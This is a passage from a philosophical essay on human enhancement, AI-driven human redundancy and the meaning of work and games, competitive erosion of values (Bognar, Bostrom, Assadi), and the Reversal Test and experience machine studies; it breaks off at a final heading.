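One of Agar's arguments concerns goods that exist only within an activity. A chess player may win prize money, but she also enjoys working out a plan, and no one can have that good without playing. Agar thinks people are right to care about such goods only where they can accurately imagine what the activity is like. A club player can follow a grandmaster's game and imagine, at least dimly, having played it, but nobody can imagine what chess would be like for a mind a thousand times quicker, or know whether such a mind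 would bother to play. Radical enhancement would therefore replace achievements that people can value with others that mean nothing to them. *Weak transhumanism*, a paper inspired by Agar, adds that enhanced people might find their own earlier achievements boring and irrelevant, which would disconnect their lives before enhancement from their lives after it.

*Should we bet on radical enhancement?* (Danaher, 2014) explains that Agar recognises this covers only part of what people value. A cure for cancer is just as useful if nobody else can understand the mind of the scientist who finds it. The argument also has the same difficulty as Williams's, because being unable to imagine a good is a reason for caution about it but not evidence that it is missing. A six-year-old cannot accurately imagine the pleasures of doing research or being married, but she has good reason to want to grow up.

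Heritable editing weakens Agar's argument in one way, because a person radically enhanced since before birth would have no earlier life to find boring or be cut off from. It strengthens the argument in another way, because her parents might never understand what she cared about. That would be a loss for the family even if her own life was full of meaning.

Effort may be easier to preserve than Kass and Agar suggest, because people already make things harder for themselves by choice. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could walk to the hole and drop the ball in, but she chooses to hit it with a club from hundreds of yards away because the rules require it. Hurka (2019) notes in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?* that people spent over $109 billion on video games in 2017.

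In *Games and the Good*, written with John Tasioulas, Thomas Hurka uses Suits's definition to explain why games are worth playing. Getting a ball into a hole is trivial, so the value of golf must lie in the process. Part of it comes from difficulty, which makes success an achievement. The rest comes from the player's attitude, because she chooses a good activity for the very feature that makes it good. (Tasioulas disagrees and thinks that the main good in games is play, not achievement.)

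On Hurka's account, enhancement doesn't have to remove difficulty. If stronger people found basketball too easy, they could raise the basket. A task's difficulty depends on the abilities of the person attempting it, and players can choose to make a game harder.

But difficulty cannot be enough for meaning. Wolf imagines a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand, which is hard work but doesn't seem to her to make his life meaningful. She suggests that basketball, like philosophy, has a value that does not depend on any one person's interest in it, and that sudoku lacks this value. The reason for the difference isn't obvious, since plenty of people enjoy both. Basketball does have teammates, opponents and a history, so perhaps it has this value because players share it with others. If so, games could fill a good part of a meaningful life, but their contribution would depend partly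 on the people who play them.

### Does meaning depend on being needed?

The worries about death and effort concern people whose bodies or minds have changed, but AI could make people unnecessary without changing either. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this an "ikigai risk", a term they take from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If AI systems made better art, did better research and outperformed people at everything else that gives their lives meaning, people might be safe and materially comfortable but have no sense of purpose.

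The former medical researcher whose experiments nobody needs still cares about curing disease, and it is still worth caring about. On Wolf's account, she has lost the chance to contribute to it. Wolf gives a similar example in an earlier essay, in which a scientist's life's work becomes useless because someone else announces the same breakthrough a few weeks before him. Capable enough AI would make every such breakthrough before human scientists could.

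Wolf thinks being useful is not enough to make a life meaningful. If Sisyphus's stone happened to scare vultures away from a village, and he neither knew nor cared, his life would be no more meaningful than before. Thaddeus Metz gives usefulness more weight. Pereira and Timmerman cite his example of Mother Teresa, whose life he thinks would have had considerable meaning even if her work had always bored her. If Metz is right, AI could deprive some people of a source of meaning that no amount of enjoyment would replace.

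Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) separates two degrees of redundancy. In **shallow redundancy**, machines do all the paid work, so people no longer need jobs, but they still have reasons to keep fit, study, run a home and bring up children. In **deep redundancy**, technology does these things better than people can. A pill provides the benefits of exercise, a machine puts knowledge straight into the brain, and a robot looks after children more patiently than a parent would. People can still do these things, but they no longer need to in order to get the results.

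Deep redundancy would affect some activities much more than others, because people often care both who does something and how well it is done.

| Activity | Main reason for it now | What remains if machines do it better |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for a cure | Patients need one | The interest of the problem |
| Going for a run | Health | The pleasure of running |
| Sewing a daughter's costume | She wants to wear it | The fact that her mother made it |
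| Visiting a brother in hospital | He is ill and wants company | Nearly everything, since he wants his sister |
| Playing chess | The game itself | Everything except the chance to be the best |

The costume and the hospital visit are Wolf's own examples of acting from love. They suggest that people would keep more meaning as friends and relatives than as researchers or doctors, as long as they still wanted each other's company. If the brother in the hospital came to prefer a machine's company, his sister would become redundant too.

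John Danaher, who wrote about Agar's book, considers how people might live well without being needed. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that paid work is bad for most people and that they should welcome its automation. He worries more that machines could leave people passive outside work and unable to contribute to things like scientific discovery. He compares two responses. In his "cyborg utopia", people merge with technology so that they can keep contributing. In his "virtual utopia", which he prefers, they stop trying to compete with machines and find their achievements in games and other worlds of their own making.

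The cyborg option shows that enhancement could help solve the problem as well as cause others. A sufficiently enhanced researcher might still help cure diseases for as long as she kept pace with the machines. But keeping pace might require changes so large that Agar's worry would apply to her.

Suits had already seen a difficulty with the virtual option. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he imagined a utopia in which nobody needs to do anything, so people spend their time playing games. At the end of the book, some inhabitants decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than those built by computers, and eventually outlaw the computers.

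Grey and Segerie raise the same doubt about artificial limits that keep people relevant. A ban on medical AI would make the researcher necessary again, but patients would die while she looked for cures that a machine could have found. She could hardly take much satisfaction in being needed if that was the result. Restrictions that harm nobody, such as a rule against computers in a chess tournament, do not have this problem.

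### Income, status and meaning

A translator who loses all her clients to AI loses her income and her standing as an expert, and readers no longer depend on her. Only the last of these is the kind of loss Yampolskiy has in mind. Public support could replace her income without restoring the others. Poverty would be a capability loss, as would losing her influence over how society treats her.

Status and meaning are especially easy to confuse. The South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol lost to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He said that even if he became the best player, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. Nobody had needed him to play Go the way patients need a cure. Because of AI, he could no longer be the best, but other professionals still found the game worth playing.

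Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, tested the value of work separately from the value of pay. They assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to receive paid work, the same amount in cash without work, or neither. Paid work improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash alone, and 66% of those who had worked were willing to continue for a while without pay.

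This is strong evidence that work matters to people for more than the money, at least where they have little else to do. It does not show that meaning was the reason, because a job also provides company, a routine and something to fill the day. A comfortable society could supply all of these without needing people's labour. Refugees in a camp also have far fewer alternatives than a well-off translator with friends and hobbies.

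Evidence about AI itself is less direct. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, ran four online experiments with 3,562 participants. People did better on tasks such as writing when they worked with AI. When they then did a task without it, they felt more in control but less motivated and more bored. The tasks were short and no one had lost a job, so the experiments cannot show how a person would feel after years of being unnecessary. They do suggest that using AI for some tasks can make the work people still do themselves less engaging.

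## Could competition and selection wear away what is valuable without anyone choosing it?

A translator who starts using AI because her rivals do may find her work duller. She might prefer that nobody used it, but she would lose clients by holding out alone. Competition could cause much larger losses in the same way, as people adopt whatever keeps them competitive and give up things they value more. For example, if parents could edit their children's genes, they might give up parts of their children's characters to help them compete.

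### What competition rewards

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom challenges the comforting belief that evolution leads towards more worthwhile forms of life. Natural selection spreads whatever helps its carriers survive and multiply. In the human past this included an appetite for play, music and friendship, but it may not always do so. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some beings devote all their effort to working and multiplying, while others keep some back for whatever makes life worth living.
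2. If both pass on their habits, the constant workers will gain more resources and have more successors.
3. The constant workers will therefore make up more and more of the population, even if they attack nobody and nobody would have chosen this outcome.

His two examples involve minds that run on computers and can copy themselves far faster than people can have children. In one, only minds that never stop working thrive, and leisure and enjoyment disappear. In the other, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs because this is cheaper, until no conscious being is left. Society might then be richer and more complex than today's without containing anyone whose life could go well or badly.

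Bostrom suggests that humour, music and dance may have evolved partly as hard-to-fake displays of health and intelligence to mates and allies. Art and play would survive if future beings still needed such displays. But he thinks these beings might find easier ways to prove their abilities, such as letting others inspect them directly.

Competition may already have pushed humanity into a change that few people wanted. Assadi gives the example of farming in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably have rejected the change, given the choice. Assadi uses the term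 "evolutionary future" for a future that competition steers in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future is not necessarily bad, and farming eventually made cities, writing and modern medicine possible.

Natural selection takes many generations to reshape the behaviour of ordinary human beings, and people's present instincts about having children do not maximise the number of their descendants (Bostrom, 2009). People who succeed at work do not reliably have larger families. For the foreseeable future, competition is more likely to change human traits through what parents choose for their children than through natural selection.

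### A race between two families

Suppose two couples can each buy an edit that makes their child taller. Tall people earn more than average, and tall men are more likely to marry. But height is a positional good, which means it gives an advantage only if other people have less of it. Bognar (2012), in *Enhancement and Equality*, models the couples' choice with the following payoffs. Each cell lists couple A's payoff first and couple B's second, and higher numbers are better.

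| | B refrains | B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A enhances** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If couple B refrains, couple A does better by enhancing, getting 2 instead of 1. If B enhances, A still does better by enhancing, getting 0 instead of −1. B faces the same choice, so both couples enhance and get 0, although both would have gotten 1 if neither had enhanced. Their children are taller, but neither couple's children have an advantage over the other's, and both couples have paid for the edit. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

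The couples may understand all this and still be unable to stop. Once other parents are buying the edit, a couple who refuse it will have a child who is shorter than the other children.

A little algebra shows which enhancements create this trap. Let *a* be the benefit a child gets whatever other people have, *p* the advantage over an unenhanced rival (which the rival loses), and *c* the cost. Whatever the other couple does, a couple gains by enhancing if *a* + *p* is greater than *c*. If both couples enhance, their advantages cancel out and each is left with *a* − *c*. They are therefore both drawn into enhancing, and both worse off for it, when

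a < c < a + p

Bognar's numbers fit an edit with *a* = 0, *p* = 2 and *c* = 1, which is purely positional.

Health is mostly free of this problem. If an edit against heart disease has a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, each couple gains 2 by buying it, and neither couple's gain reduces the other's. Bostrom (2003), in *Human Genetic Enhancements*, adds that a healthier person may benefit others too, for instance by being less likely to infect them.

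Intelligence is a mixed case. Bostrom notes that most people would like to be a bit smarter even if it did nothing for their standing, and that clever people pay more tax and make better company, but they also take good jobs that others would have had. Allen Buchanan argues that intelligence becomes more useful as more people have it, since many very able people can do things that a few cannot. Bognar accepts this but points out that the competitive losses could still be larger than the gains, and that nobody can tell before knowing what the technology is like.

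Families in this game could lose something other than money. Suppose an edit made children study harder by weakening their desire to play. Parents might dislike this and buy the edit anyway, because their child would otherwise fall behind. If every family bought it, the best universities would still admit the same number of students, but all the children would enjoy childhood less. This would be a value risk even if no family had more descendants than any other.

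Competition to enhance children might also never end. If each enhancement were soon outdated, parents would have to keep paying for new ones. Robert Sparrow calls this prospect an "enhanced rat race" in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015).

### Who would fall behind?

The two couples in Bognar's game start out equal, but real families differ in wealth. Even if a rich and a poor couple pay the same price for a useless edit, the poor couple gives up more, because they had more urgent uses for the money.

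Bognar expects rich people to be the first to benefit from genetic medicine, as they were with earlier medical discoveries. Before the 18th century, Europe's rulers lived about as long as their subjects. Then they began to buy expensive new treatments, such as cinchona bark for malaria and inoculation against smallpox. By the early 1800s, members of the English royal family lived an average of 12.5 years longer than the general population. Bognar argues that such health gains can make other people worse off even though health is not positional, because healthier people compete better for jobs.

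He uses a second game to show how enhancement could divide people who start out equal. Two people compete for a prize worth 1. If neither enhances, each gets ½. If only one does, that person gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets (1 − *s*)/2, where *s* is the social cost of widespread enhancement, such as weaker solidarity. When *s* is 2, a person who enhances against an enhanced rival gets −½, which is worse than the 0 they would get by not enhancing. Each person therefore wants to enhance only if the other does not. In a large population where people meet in pairs, the share who enhance settles at 1/*s*, which is half when *s* is 2 and a quarter when *s* is 4.

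High social costs might therefore limit enhancement to a small elite instead of preventing it. Bognar thinks the elite would probably be people who were already well off, since they can best bear the risk. However, the model assumes that one person's enhancement takes the whole prize from the other, which fits a contest for a single job much better than protection against disease.

Genetic technology could also reduce inequality. Bostrom suggests that curing serious inherited diseases may be easier than improving healthy people, in which case the people with the worst genetic luck would gain first. He and Bognar favour considering public funding for people who could not afford a beneficial enhancement. Without such funding, those people would mainly face a capability loss, because they would have fewer opportunities and less influence.

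### When selecting one trait changes another

Parents who selected only for intelligence might change their children's characters by accident. Animal breeders often find that choosing animals for one trait changes others too, an effect known as correlated response. It can happen because one gene affects several traits, or because genes for different traits lie close together and parents tend to pass them on together. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) describes mice that scientists engineered to learn better by giving them extra copies of one gene. The mice were also more sensitive to pain.

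The size of the effect depends on the genetic correlation, which measures how closely the genetic influences on two traits go together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that they are unrelated. In the simplest model,

shift in the second trait = genetic correlation × shift in the selected trait

Genetic standard deviations measure how much people differ because of their genes. If selection raises intelligence by 2 of these units, kindness rises by 0.4 units if its genetic correlation with intelligence is 0.2, and falls by the same amount if the correlation is −0.2.

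The change in behaviour would be smaller, because upbringing and experience also make people differ. Its size in ordinary standard deviations is the genetic change multiplied by the square root of the second trait's heritability (the share of the differences between people that is due to genes). If the heritability of kindness is 40%, a fall of 0.4 genetic standard deviations lowers kindness by about 0.25 ordinary standard deviations. The average person would then be about as kind as someone who used to be at the 40th percentile.

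Few people might notice a small drop in average warmth in daily life, but it would matter more at the extremes. Suppose that the coldest 2.3% of people cause a large share of the cruelty in a society. If the whole bell curve for warmth moved down by 0.25 standard deviations, about 4% of people would be as cold as that group had been.

Embryo selection could not cause a change this large in one generation. If intelligence is 50% heritable, 2 genetic standard deviations equal about 21 IQ points, but Nucleus claims an average gain of only 7. With the same correlation of −0.2, a gain of 7 points would lower kindness by about 0.08 ordinary standard deviations.

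The real correlation between intelligence and kindness is poorly known. Savage, Jansen and colleagues (*Nature Genetics*, 2018) studied the genetics of intelligence in about 270,000 people and found a positive genetic correlation with autism, of roughly 0.2, and negative correlations with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and with neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low. None of these traits is a measure of kindness. Warrier and colleagues (*Translational Psychiatry*, 2018) came closer with an empathy questionnaire answered by about 47,000 people, and found a genetic correlation of about −0.27 between empathy scores and autism.

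These two results don't show that genes for intelligence reduce empathy. If intelligence has a correlation of 0.2 with autism, and empathy one of −0.27, the correlation between intelligence and empathy could be anything from almost −1 to about 0.9. An empathy questionnaire also measures more than kindness. Many autistic people find others hard to read but care about them a great deal.

Karlsson Linnér and colleagues (*Nature Genetics*, 2019) studied risk-taking using data on more than a million people, but their genetic score explained only about 1.6% of the differences in how willing people said they were to take risks. People with a genetic tendency towards risk-taking were also more likely to smoke, drink and drive too fast. The same boldness might lead one person to start a company and another to crash a car, so whether more risk-taking would be good or bad depends on the kind of risk.

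Genetic estimates of personality are improving but still capture only a small part of it. In a 2025 preprint covering at least 600,000 people for each trait, Schwaba and colleagues found that common genetic variants explained about 5% to 9% of the differences between people in five broad personality traits. One of these traits, agreeableness, is probably the closest standard measure of kindness.

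Genetic correlations can also mislead, even in huge samples. Border and colleagues (*Science*, 2022) showed that the way people choose partners can inflate them. If clever people tended to marry kind people, their children would inherit variants for both, and the two traits would look genetically linked even if no gene affected both. Selecting the cleverest of several sibling embryos might then change kindness much less than the correlation predicted. Most of the data also come from people of European ancestry. Repeated selection can change the correlations too.

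Parents could guard against an unwanted shift by selecting embryos for agreeableness as well as intelligence. But they would have to accept a smaller gain in intelligence, and they would need a score that predicted agreeableness.

### What could slow it down?

Parents do not all want the same things, and most want their children to be happy. Pearce expects parents to choose genes for both happiness and intelligence, making each generation happier than the last. This is a serious reply to Bostrom, whose argument assumes that nobody is selecting for happiness. But Pearce expects this because no parent wants a "low-status depressive" child. Varied tastes prevent a race only if families are competing for different things, and parents who all want high status for their children are back in the two-couple game.

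A change through embryo selection or editing would also be slow. Pearce thinks the gains would build up over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years, and few births involve IVF today. That leaves plenty of time to notice a problem if someone is looking for it. Schools and companies test intelligence all the time, but nobody regularly measures how kind a population is, and a fall of 0.08 standard deviations would be very hard to detect. People also can't always stop a change they notice. Hunter-gatherers could presumably see farmers taking over their land but could not stop them.

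Culture can change much faster than genes. Attitudes to slavery, violence and the position of women have changed enormously within a few generations, far too quickly for genetic change to explain. Better schools or kinder child-rearing could easily make up for a small genetic shift. But cultures compete too, and a country or company can gain an advantage by making people work longer or care less about outsiders. The speed of cultural change is therefore a reason to worry less about genetic erosion and more about cultural erosion.

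Governments could also stop rewarding this competition between parents and assign school places by lottery. *The Race for Elite Destinations* (2026), an economic model of school competition in South Korea, separates education that teaches children something from effort that only improves their ranking. If every family puts the same extra effort into ranking, the score needed for admission rises to match and no child's chances improve. A lottery makes this effort pointless, but learning is still worthwhile. It would also give parents less reason to buy a genetic edit that only helped in exams.

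In the Korean model, competition makes each child more expensive, which affects whether parents have another. If the parents who compete hardest had fewer children as a result, natural selection would select against their traits.

However, removing the prize can reduce effort. *Allocating Positional Goods* (2024), another economic model, finds that competition on merit gets the most total effort out of students but often makes them worse off, so lotteries or coarser grades could help them. A society might accept less effort in a race for prestige, but it would be more reluctant to do so when people are training to be surgeons. Bostrom suggests instead taxing or otherwise discouraging purely positional enhancements and subsidising those that benefit everyone, though he admits that measuring all the effects would be hard.

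None of this works as well between countries, because no government can remove the advantage of being more powerful than its rivals. The New Atlantis' *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* (2025), an opinion essay by Bill Drexel, warns that AI will make genetic enhancement much more powerful and that China may be willing to use it. Drexel points out that the Chinese genomics company BGI has looked for the genetic basis of IQ. This is a reason to watch for a race, but a research project falls far short of a national enhancement programme. Enhancement would also be a poor way to win an urgent contest, because a government would have to wait 20 years or more for the children to become scientists or soldiers.

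### When would the loss be permanent?

Bostrom's remedy for harmful evolution is global coordination to change what competition rewards. Humanity might, for example, tax beings that do nothing but work and multiply, and subsidise those that live worthwhile lives. The policy would have to cover everyone, because those outside it could grow faster and eventually take over. Bostrom calls a body able to enforce such a policy a "singleton", meaning a single decision-making authority at the highest level. His *What is a Singleton?* (2006) explains that a world government is only one possible form, and that all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems.

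Such an authority could be worse than the erosion it prevented. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a totalitarian world state could last much longer than earlier tyrannies. Its leaders would have no freer country to compare themselves with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. A singleton that went wrong in this way would be a capability risk for almost everyone. Even a benign one would use resources for enforcement and give up some economic growth.

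Assadi describes two other ways to escape an evolutionary future. Independent countries could coordinate closely enough to ban practices that are useful in competition but that nobody wants. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their competitors, as the people of the remote Andaman Islands once could because farmers had no ships that could reach them. If competition is certain to win without any of these protections, then

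P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier protections are missing. Someone who put the three at 80%, 70% and 50% would have to accept at least a 28% chance of an evolutionary future. (These numbers are only an illustration, and Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate.) The calculation gives the chance that competition will decide the future, and says nothing about how bad that future would be.

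For genetic changes to cause a permanent loss, several further things would have to be true:

- **The harmful trait would have to stay useful.** Assadi notes that rapid technological change keeps altering what gives people an advantage, so selection has little time to favour any one set of practices. If technology eventually stopped advancing, the same practices could remain dominant indefinitely.
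- **Almost everyone would have to have it.** If a large group kept the older variants, those variants could spread again.
- **People would have to be unable or unwilling to reverse it.** Bostrom argues that later generations could undo an edit with another edit, probably more easily than their ancestors had made it.

A slight fall in average kindness would not meet these conditions. Plenty of kind people would remain, and they could recognise the problem and select for kindness. Genetic change is even less likely to cause the total loss of consciousness that Bostrom imagines, since parents would hardly choose children who felt nothing. His digital minds are a more serious case because they could copy and alter themselves quickly.

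The greatest danger for edited humans is that they might stop wanting to reverse the change. Bostrom imagines parents who try to make their children less violent and accidentally make them too submissive or complacent. If those children were content with shallow lives and passed the same values on, humanity could get stuck even with the technology to change back. He therefore recommends starting with longer healthy lives, better memory and greater intelligence, which should help people make wiser choices later. Whether greater intelligence would help depends partly on how it correlates with traits such as kindness, which is unknown. If more intelligent people also cared less about kindness, they would be less likely to repair its loss.

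## If technology changes what people value, who can say that the change is for the worse?

Bostrom's complacent children would not ask anyone to rescue them, because they would like their lives. Most people in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) like theirs too. The World State grows embryos in bottles, divides them into five castes and plays recordings to sleeping children until each is glad to belong to their caste. Adults have undemanding work, plenty of sex and a drug, soma, for bad moods. Nearly all of them would sincerely say that this is a good way to live, because the state has trained them to think so.

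The rulers in Huxley's *Brave New World* stunt most of the population, and this capability loss is part of what is wrong with that world. But suppose a gentler state left everyone healthy and intelligent and changed only their values, so that nobody cared about truth, art or lasting love. Most readers would still object, and the citizens would not understand why.

It is hard to say who is right. If readers judge the citizens by present values, they assume that the values of their own time and place are correct, and people in every earlier period could have assumed the same about theirs. If readers judge the citizens by the citizens' own values, any conditioning that works will seem justified, because it makes the citizens approve of the result.

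### The Reversal Test

Some hostility to new ways of living may be status quo bias, a preference for a state of affairs only because it is the present one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% wanted the more reliable service. Some customers may have adapted to the service they had, but it is unlikely that so many had been supplied with what suited them best.

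Bostrom and Ord's test looks for the same bias in arguments about enhancement:

1. Someone claims that raising a trait would make things worse overall.
2. Ask them whether lowering it would make things better.
3. If they think that lowering it would also make things worse, they are claiming that the present level is better than any level near it.
4. Ask them why. If they have no good answer, they may be biased towards the status quo.

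Take intelligence. Critics have said that cleverer people would get bored more quickly, compete harder and invent worse weapons. Yet hardly any of these critics would want a town to make its residents slightly less intelligent by putting lead in the water. If G(x) is how good things are when average intelligence is x, and d is a small change, they believe that

G(x − d) < G(x) and G(x + d) < G(x)

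In other words, they think humanity is at a peak. Average intelligence could have settled at many levels, and few of those can be peaks, so it would be surprising if the present level were one.

Some critics of enhancement pass Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. Sandel thinks ambitious parents already have too much control over their children. Since he would welcome a change in the opposite direction, Bostrom and Ord accept that he may not be biased. Kass's Council on Bioethics, by contrast, shared Kass's worry about much longer lives but said that it would not want to shorten lives and that it did not consider the present lifespan ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that it should have explained why a change in either direction would be bad.

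### Good reasons to leave a trait alone

A person can also pass the test by showing that the present level is best, or that the downsides of moving away from it would be too great.

**Evolution may not have set human intelligence at the best level for modern life.** People now need to read, calculate and concentrate on abstract material, and a large brain has fewer drawbacks now that food is plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans. The case for trusting evolution is stronger for the heart, because natural selection would have weeded out hearts that were much too large or small for the body, and hearts still do the same job that they did in the Stone Age. Success in evolution also doesn't guarantee that people's lives go well.

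**The change itself may be expensive.** If everyone became four inches taller, they would need new clothes, cars and doorways, and would gain almost nothing. Higher intelligence would have costs too, such as new school curricula, but people would pay them once and benefit for as long as the improvement lasted. A change with a one-off cost *c* and a yearly benefit *b* that lasts *T* years is worthwhile if *b* × *T* > *c*.

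**The possible losses may be much larger than the possible gains.** A 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 200 together have an expected value of 9 − 20, or −11, so caution would be sensible. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty also includes unexpected benefits. A tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, could not have foreseen music or science if it had been deciding whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. Bostrom and Ord add that greater intelligence would help people deal with pandemics and other threats. It might also help someone start a pandemic, and they do not estimate which effect would be larger.

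### The Double Reversal Test

These exceptions leave room for argument, because people can exaggerate the costs and risks of a change they already dislike. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a second thought experiment:

1. A poison gets into the water supply and slightly lowers everyone's intelligence. Nobody can remove it, but doctors have a safe gene therapy that would permanently raise intelligence by the same amount. Most people would want to use it.
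2. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. Because the therapy is permanent, people will end up more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add more poison to stop this from happening.
3. The population will then be as intelligent as if healthy people had used the therapy in the first place. Anyone who accepts this outcome after the poisoning needs a reason to reject it without the poisoning.

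The case distinguishes two meanings of "the status quo", the present level of a trait and what happens if nobody interferes. People must first interfere to keep intelligence where it is, and later to stop it from rising. Someone who objects to enhancement only because it is unfamiliar will find it hard to explain why they would leave the water alone.

The two situations do differ in one respect. By the time the poison disappears, people have used the therapy for years and know that it is safe. A critic worried about unknown side effects could reasonably accept the therapy then and refuse it now. But this difference doesn't support the claim that higher intelligence would be bad in itself.

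### Do the tests work when the trait is a value?

Intelligence is a convenient example for the Reversal Test because people with very different values can all use intelligence. The test is much less decisive about values themselves. Suppose geneticists could adjust how much people care about strangers compared with their own families. Many people would think a large change in either direction would be bad, because they would be judging it with the same feelings that the edit would alter. However much someone cares about strangers, they will tend to think that amount is about right.

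It is therefore unsurprising that people's present values seem best to them, and this isn't good evidence that those values are best. The citizens of the gentler Brave New World would also conclude that their own values were best, because they would see no reason to become more or less attached to one another.

People can find fault with their own values. Many wish they were more patient, for example, or cared more about strangers. But they need some standard for judging their values, and the Reversal Test does not provide one.

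### Would people leave an illusion they were used to?

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) thought that people care about more than how their lives feel. He imagined an "experience machine" that could give someone any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, believing that everything was real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, and they do. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 students chose reality. Philosophers have often treated this reaction as a refutation of hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. If they are right, contented people can be missing something important without knowing it.

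The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were really just refusing to give up the lives they had. For *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (de Brigard, 2010), he reversed the question. He asked 72 students to imagine learning that they had been connected to a machine by mistake and that their whole lives so far had been a computer program. They could stay connected or return to reality. He gave a different description of reality to each group of 24, with these results, as The Chronicle of Higher Education reported:

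| What the students learned about their real lives | Chose reality | Stayed in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| They were in a maximum security prison | 13% | 87% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

If the students had valued reality as much as Nozick thought people do, many more of them would have chosen to leave, especially for a life in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people tend to prefer whatever life they have, real or not. In another version, he stressed that life outside would be nothing like the life the students knew, and 59% preferred to stay.

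The experiment is a good reason to distrust quick reactions to the machine, but it does not show that status quo bias explains all of them. With 24 students in a group, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 30% to 70%. De Brigard also didn't ask similar students Nozick's original question. And leaving the machine would have meant losing everyone the students knew, which is a good reason to stay apart from status quo bias.

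Later studies suggest that relationships matter a lot. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), 42% of 140 people said they should enter a machine alone. When Weijers told another 101 people that their friends and family had already entered machines of their own, 68% said they should.

Weijers had also tried to measure how much of the original reaction came from status quo bias. He described a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine, where he had enjoyed himself more, so neither choice would preserve the status quo. About 55% of students thought the stranger should choose the machine, compared with 16% who would enter Nozick's machine. Neutralising the status quo accounted for only 12 points of the roughly 40-point gap, while choosing for someone else accounted for another 12 and removing distractions in Nozick's story for 16.

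Weijers's machine still offered a more enjoyable life than reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people said the stranger should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls it a serious mistake not to let people answer that the lives were equally good. However, when Rowland asked people to explain their answers, only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. So most people seem to value reality for its own sake, though many would give it up for enough happiness or to avoid losing the people they love.

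Huxley's citizens are in much the same position as De Brigard's students. Their wish to keep their lives is weak evidence that those lives are good. Some of our revulsion at those lives is probably dislike of the unfamiliar.

### Is it reasonable to favour what already exists?

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when people could replace them with something more valuable. One reason is that people can value a particular thing, not only the amount of value in it. A town might keep its medieval church even if an architect could build a slightly finer one on the site. Another reason is that people have special relationships with things. Cohen was fond of an old eraser he had used for decades, and he would have hated to lose it even though he could easily have bought another. Like Sandel, he also suggests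 that people should accept some things as given.

Cohen's view offers an answer to the Reversal Test. Someone who wants to preserve human love as it is now does not have to claim that it is the best kind possible. They can say that it is valuable and already exists, and that they would not swap it for something slightly better. This bias towards existing things applies only to those that are valuable, so it gives no reason to preserve malaria or cruelty.

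But it is not clear how strong the bias should be. According to *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Cohen declined to say how far people should act on the bias when it conflicts with other considerations. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, says that people who want to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. The church would then be worth keeping because it was worth more than the new building, so a good enough replacement could outweigh it.

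The bias also favours whatever happens to exist. After a few centuries, citizens of the gentler Brave New World could use Cohen's argument to protect their own games, songs and easy friendships. He gives people living now a reason not to begin the change, but he does not show that people living after it would be worse off.

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar worries that enhanced people's achievements would mean nothing to us. He also argues for what he calls species-relativism, the view that some things are properly valuable to humans without being valuable to every possible kind of being. On this view, humans can be partial to human ways of living, much as parents are partial to their own children.

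Partiality of this sort is often reasonable. A mother doesn't need to prove that her son is better than the boy next door to help him with his homework. But she would be wrong to infer that the other boy's life is worth less. Posthumans could also be just as partial to their own ways of living. Agar also needs to explain why being human justifies partiality when belonging to a particular race does not. His view applies less to Huxley's citizens, who are still human.

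### Choices that change the chooser

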